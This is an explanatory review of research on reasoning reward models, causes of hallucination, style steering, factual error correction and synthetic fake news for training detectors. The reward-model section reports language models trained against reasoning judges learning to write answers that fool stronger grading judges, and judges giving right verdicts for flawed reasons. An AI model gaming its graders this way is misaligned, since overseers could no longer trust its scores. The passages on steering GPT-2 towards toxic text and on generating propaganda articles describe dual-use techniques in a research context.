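The RM-R1 paper presents interpretability as a main advantage of its model and illustrates it with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and Chatbot B explains seven. A version of the model trained without distillation prefers A for its coverage. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight, 40%, and prefers B, partly because A's list includes items such as "vision loss" that it calls "not typical of sickle-cell disease". The paper credits RM-R1 with correctly identifying inaccuracies.

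But vision loss is a recognized complication of the disease, because the misshapen red cells can block the small blood vessels that supply the retina. The judgment counts such items against A as "inaccurate or uncommon", although "not typical" is defensible if it means that vision loss is a complication and not an everyday symptom. B may still be the better answer, since it describes the disease's characteristic attacks of pain. In that case, RM-R1 reached a reasonable verdict partly for a bad reason, and its training would have given it full reward.

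This seems to happen often. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' criticisms with those written by human annotators. When a 7B version of RM-R1 chose the right answer, its criticism was flawed 44% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model marked a criticism as flawed if it overlapped too little with the annotators' main points, so a sound objection that no annotator raised would count as a flaw. The 7B model is also among the weakest in the RM-R1 family. Even so, a reader who trusted its explanations whenever the verdict was right would often be misled.

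Training a judge on verdicts alone may make its reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of human annotators' reasons a judge recovered. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts, the share fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their experiments show a model taking shortcuts, with no evidence that it intended to deceive. When they rewarded a judgment only to the extent that both its verdict and its reasons matched the annotators', the share of reasons recovered rose to 37%, and accuracy improved on RM-Bench and a second benchmark.

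Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. Verdict-only training raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of judgments on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. To fix this, they added a second model that is given one criterion at a time and never the final verdict. The judge gets extra reward when its judgments match that model's, so it can't just award every criterion to the answer it has already picked. This raised both figures, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

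Even when a model's reasons agree with human reasons, they may not have caused its verdict. RM-R1 writes its verdict last, so the earlier text can influence it, but the model may favor one answer from the start and write a rubric to fit. Some of its training examples were produced this way, because o3 already had the correct verdict when it wrote the justification. Editing the rubric or the evaluation halfway through and checking whether the verdict changes would test for this, but *RM-R1* reports no such test.

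### Does a better judge train a better model?

The RM-R1 team tested their reward model only on benchmarks. They did not use it to train a language model, which is what reward models are for.

Training a language model with RM-R1 as the judge would take a lot of computation. A scalar model needs one pass per answer, while RM-R1 may write thousands of tokens per comparison. The RM-R1 paper suggests letting the judge work on one batch while the language model writes the next, which shortens the wait but saves no computation. RM-R1 also compares answers in pairs, whereas GRPO needs a reward for each answer. Comparing every pair among eight answers would take 28 judgments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges that score one answer at a time, and still needed 32 graphics processors for the judge in addition to the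 32 that trained the model.

The researchers tested whether reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the training data for smaller judges and later to grade the language models trained with those judges. With judges that answered immediately, reward hacking occurred as usual, and the language models' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but only because the language models had learned to write answers that deceived it. Such answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular benchmark, where an 8B model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. High scores from a second, stronger judge therefore don't rule out reward hacking.

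Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got a different result in creative writing. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately, at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained better writing models, as rated by a 32B reference judge. With 4B judges, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 on a chess-style rating scale and then fell to 501, while the model trained by the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961.

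The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and found this essential. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts alone, and the reference judge that graded the results answered without reasoning, which may have favored judges that did the same. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. RM-R1 falls between the two because it imitated strong models' reasoning but took its labels from other sources. We can't tell from its benchmark scores which study's result would apply to it.

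The most encouraging result comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, an 8B agent trained only on whether its final answers were correct scored 34.0% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Adding a reasoning reward model's score to the training raised this to 36.9%. Also training the agent to revise its attempts using the reward model's written criticism raised it to 43.7%. A scalar reward model could not have supplied that criticism, though the agent trained with it also made two attempts at each question during training instead of one.

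## What has Ji's group done to make language models more truthful and controllable?

Ji's group has proposed one cause of false answers, which it calls knowledge overshadowing, in which a model has learned the right answer but a more common association displaces it. The group's experiments support this explanation for a narrow kind of error, and much of what people call hallucination has other causes. Ji and her co-authors have also developed a way to steer a model's style, a system that corrects false claims, and a method of generating fake news to train detectors.

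### How common knowledge displaces rare knowledge

In one of the group's examples, a language model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". Text about North Korea mentions Kim so often that this association outweighs the word "singer". The model combines pieces of true statements into a false one, so this error can occur even if every sentence in the training data is true.

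Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. When they asked it for "outstanding female AI scientists", its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The count probably missed some mentions, because the list also included Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman. A true count of zero would weaken their explanation, since a model can't have learned something that never appeared in its training text.

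For a more controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts. In the location task, many events might take place in Dubai and a few in Istanbul. The researchers then asked about the Istanbul events and recorded how often the model said "Dubai". They divided this rate by how often the model correctly said "Dubai" for the Dubai events, to correct for models that hadn't learned the common answer either. If the two rates are 40% and 80%, the relative hallucination rate is 50%.

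For Llama-2-7B, this rate was 51.2% when the common answer was 10 times as frequent as the rare one and 74.4% when it was 100 times as frequent, even though the training data included the right answer in every case.

### The log-linear law

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into a formula. They relate the relative hallucination rate R to three variables:

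- **Popularity, P:** the number of training statements with the common fact, divided by the number with the rare one.
- **Length, L:** the length of the whole prompt, divided by the length of the part that sets the rare fact apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" does so, and L is 7/1 = 7.
- **Size, S:** the number of weights in the model.

The law has a separate equation for each:

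R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a variable adds the same amount to the rate. The Llama-2-7B figures from 2024 roughly fit, since each doubling of the frequency ratio added about seven percentage points. The line has to flatten eventually, though, and on artificial data the same model reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

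To test the law, the team trained models with 160 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them set each frequency exactly. They varied one quantity at a time, and the error rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that quantity. They used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, which is like predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

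That is a good result for a controlled experiment. But the random data came to at most about 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model trains on, and real facts are phrased in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure precisely how popular real-world knowledge is. The law therefore can't be used to predict the hallucinations of a model trained on the web, although the abstract refers to predicting them before training.

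The claim about size is the most surprising, because larger models usually know more. The team attributes the effect to larger models compressing their training data more efficiently and losing some of the distinctions that rare facts depend on. The group's earlier results are less clear. In the 2024 experiments on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found an average rate of 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for one about 17 times as large. But at a ratio of 50 to 1, the smallest model had the higher rate, 92.6% against 87.0%.

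The 2025 paper shows mathematically that a bound on a model's error for the common fact gets tighter as P and L grow. This fits the idea that the model generalizes the common pattern too far. But the argument doesn't derive the logarithm, and the bound doesn't apply to the rare fact.

The evidence from large commercial models is anecdotal. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. With a longer description of the box, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. The extra text increases L, but one pair of prompts can't show that L caused the change.

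### Recovering the rare answer

The team's remedy, CoDA, changes how a model picks its next word and needs no further training. It hides one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions barely change, the model was probably ignoring that word. CoDA then scores each plausible next word y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

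Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. The model gives Bengio, a Canadian, a probability of 0.40 with the full prompt and 0.50 with "African" hidden, and it gives an African researcher 0.05 and 0.01. Ordinary decoding picks Bengio. CoDA scores Bengio at log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22 and the African researcher at log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61, so the model names the African researcher.

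Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with seven billion weights. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, before and after.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Overshadowing (artificial data) | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

The abstract reports the best single result on each dataset, gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 percentage points. On the other MemoTrap tasks, the models gained 5.5 to 9.2 points. CoDA still beat every alternative the team tried, including chain-of-thought prompting.

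But two of these tests measure obedience to the prompt more than truthfulness. In MemoTrap, the model must end a well-known proverb with the wrong word. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a source document with a random name, and the model must give that name even though it is false. CoDA made little difference on ordinary knowledge tests. Llama-2-7B's score went from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad exam. CoDA therefore helps when a model overlooks part of its instructions, but there is little sign that it makes a model more accurate in general.

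The team also used the comparison of predictions to warn of a hallucination before the model answers. The method's accuracy ranged from 18% to 53%, which is too low to rely on. Asking the models whether they were confident was far worse, with an accuracy of at most 5.3%.

### Overshadowing or guessing?

Overshadowing can't explain errors that a model learned from false or outdated text, made-up claims about things that never appeared in its training data, or sycophantic agreement with a user's mistake.

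A rival explanation is that training rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Developers who train for high scores on such tests therefore produce models that rarely answer "I don't know". Under this explanation, a model can hallucinate about any fact it is unsure of, whether or not a more popular fact competes with it.

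Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, removes this incentive in its knowledge test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. The rate measures how readily a model guesses, not how often it is wrong overall, so a model that makes fewer errors can have a higher rate. A model with 90 right answers and 6 wrong ones out of 100 has a rate of 60%, while one with 40 right and 12 wrong has a rate of 20%.

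In fall 2026, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate in Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%), followed by the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers (68%) but was not among the three models with the lowest rates, so answering correctly and declining to answer when unsure are evidently different abilities.

The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. (The firm revised the questions in October, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the Gemini models.) Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the drop must have come from the newer model declining to answer more often. This fits the incentive explanation better than overshadowing.

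The two explanations are compatible because overshadowing mainly affects which false answer a model gives, while incentives affect whether it answers at all. Overshadowing may matter most when a model is confidently wrong, since a model that overlooks the word "singer" has no basis for lowering its confidence. AA-Omniscience doesn't sort wrong answers by cause, so it can't show how common such errors are.

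### LM-Steer: changing a model's style

CoDA makes a model give more weight to a word it had neglected. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023, with Ji as last author) presents LM-Steer, which changes the style of all the text a model generates.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the context vector c. Every word v in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output embedding e_v. The model multiplies the two lists together entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the word's score, c · e_v. Words with higher scores are more probable. LM-Steer replaces each embedding with

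e′_v = e_v + εWe_v

W is a square table of numbers that the method learns from examples, and ε is a number that the user sets. The word's new score is c · e_v + ε(c · We_v). Unlike ExPO, which changes all of a model's weights, LM-Steer leaves them unchanged and learns an addition, which for GPT-2 Large is only 0.2% of the model's size.

The researchers trained W for toxicity by adjusting it to make non-toxic text more probable when ε was a small positive value and toxic text more probable when ε was negative. After training, the sign of ε determines whether the model shifts toward non-toxic or toxic text, and its size determines how strongly. Suppose c · We_v is −300 for an insult and zero for a neutral word. With ε = 0.005, the insult's score falls by 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely relative to the neutral word. With ε = −0.005, it becomes about 4.5 times more likely.

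Han and colleagues had the models continue short prompts and used automatic classifiers to rate the results. The figures below are for the smallest GPT-2. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower figure means more fluent text.

| Goal | Measure | Original | Steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | Probability of toxic text | 52.0% | 12.9% | 25.5 → 36.9 |
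| More positive | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | 50.0% | 90.5% | 29.3 → 54.4 |
| More negative | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | 50.0% | 10.1% | 29.3 → 51.4 |

The steering works, but it makes the text considerably less fluent. In one of the paper's examples, a strongly detoxified model writes a muddled sentence about what people are watching on Netflix. People also saw a smaller difference in toxicity than the classifier measured. When four students compared outputs from LM-Steer and ordinary GPT-2, they judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 19.0%, and called the rest ties.

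The method works on word choice, so it can't stop a politely worded lie. It may also suppress harmless words. The words W affected most were mainly insults, but they included "disabled" and "Republicans", presumably because abusive comments often contain those words.

The same control can make a model more toxic. With ε at −0.005, GPT-2 Large began its continuation with "What moron said that stupid comment", where the unsteered model had written about car engines. Anyone who can edit a model's embeddings can flip the sign of ε, and as few as 30 training examples were enough for a strong effect on toxicity. Han and colleagues suggested looking for similar controls in a model's hidden layers, and later research on steering has largely focused there.

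### Correcting a false claim from evidence

LM-Steer does not check whether a sentence is true, which requires evidence. The group's work on misinformation includes ZeroFEC, a method that uses evidence to correct claims, which Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) presented in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*. ZeroFEC takes a claim and a passage of reliable text and rewrites the claim to agree with the passage. It needs no training on examples of corrected claims.

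One of their test claims was that the sitcom *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix. The evidence described the show as "airing as a Netflix original series". ZeroFEC works in five steps:

1. It picks out the parts of the claim that could be wrong, including "won't air on Netflix".
2. It turns each part into a question, here "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?"
3. It answers the question from the evidence: "Yes".
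4. It turns the question and answer into a statement: "Fuller House airs on Netflix."
5. It scores every candidate statement and keeps the best.

The score adds two numbers, one for how well the evidence supports the statement (0.72 here) and one for how many words the statement shares with the original claim (0.71). The original claim is also a candidate, so ZeroFEC can leave a true claim unchanged.

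An earlier system changed the claim to say that the show isn't airing on HBO. Huang and colleagues call such a correction factual but unfaithful, because it may have been true but the evidence doesn't mention HBO. The distinction comes naturally to researchers in information extraction, where a record has to follow from its source.

Three graduate students judged 79.7% of ZeroFEC's corrections faithful to the evidence on 100 claims about topics in Wikipedia, compared with 50.9% for a model trained on 58,000 examples. On 40 biomedical claims, they judged 41.3% of ZeroFEC's corrections faithful, compared with 61.0% for the trained model. Additional training on biomedical questions raised ZeroFEC's score to 62.8%, which is ahead of the trained model by less than one claim out of 40.

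The test gave ZeroFEC the right evidence, which a fact-checker has to find first. A single modern language model can now carry out all five steps, so the specialized components are mostly of historical interest, but each correction still has to be checked against its source.

### Writing fake news to catch fake news

Fake news detectors often have to classify an article without accompanying evidence, and they need many training examples. Reliable examples are scarce because even untrustworthy sites publish true stories and false articles soon disappear. Huang, McKeown and colleagues (2022) therefore generated their own in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, which ACL published in 2023 with Ji as senior author.

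They first read about 40 false articles by human writers. More than half mixed false information with true, and about a third used propaganda techniques. Earlier generators had made up most or all of an article, so the team tried to imitate the human pattern more closely.

The researchers started with real news reports from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. One model found the most important sentence in each report, and another replaced it with a plausible alternative. A replacement that only rephrases the original isn't false, so they used a third model to penalize replacements that followed from the original. This cut the share of such replacements from 7.8% to 3.2%.

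The team then added propaganda to some of the articles in two ways. They invented quotations from authorities, such as a statement by Egypt's president about clashes in Cairo, and they added emotive wording, such as changing "clashes" to "deadly clashes". Crowd workers searched trustworthy news sources and discarded any generated sentence they found to be accurate. The finished dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them real.

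The researchers trained detectors on PropaNews and tested them on human-written articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had assessed. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random false article above a random true one, for which chance is 50%. On the PolitiFact articles, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa scored 65.3%, compared with 57.7% for the best earlier training data. On the Snopes articles, it scored 53.0%, compared with 48.4%. Across both detectors and both test sets, the gains ranged from 3.6 to 7.7 points. (The abstract calls them F1 scores, a different measure, but they match the differences in AUC.)

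PropaNews was better training data than its predecessors, but a detector that scores 53% is barely better than chance. Propaganda helped on the PolitiFact articles, where RoBERTa's score fell to 61.8% without it. On the Snopes articles, it made almost no difference to RoBERTa but raised the other detector, Grover, from 50.9% to 54.1%. Generating more articles stopped helping once the dataset was about five times as large, and detectors trained on actual fake news still did better. A detector that reads only the article can learn what disinformation tends to sound like but can't check the facts, so it may miss a false report written in sober prose.

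Huang, McKeown and colleagues also assumed that people write most disinformation themselves. Since ChatGPT's release, propagandists have been able to have a language model write it, and this paper's generator would have suited that purpose. The researchers recognized the danger and kept the generator private, but released the articles and the detectors' code.
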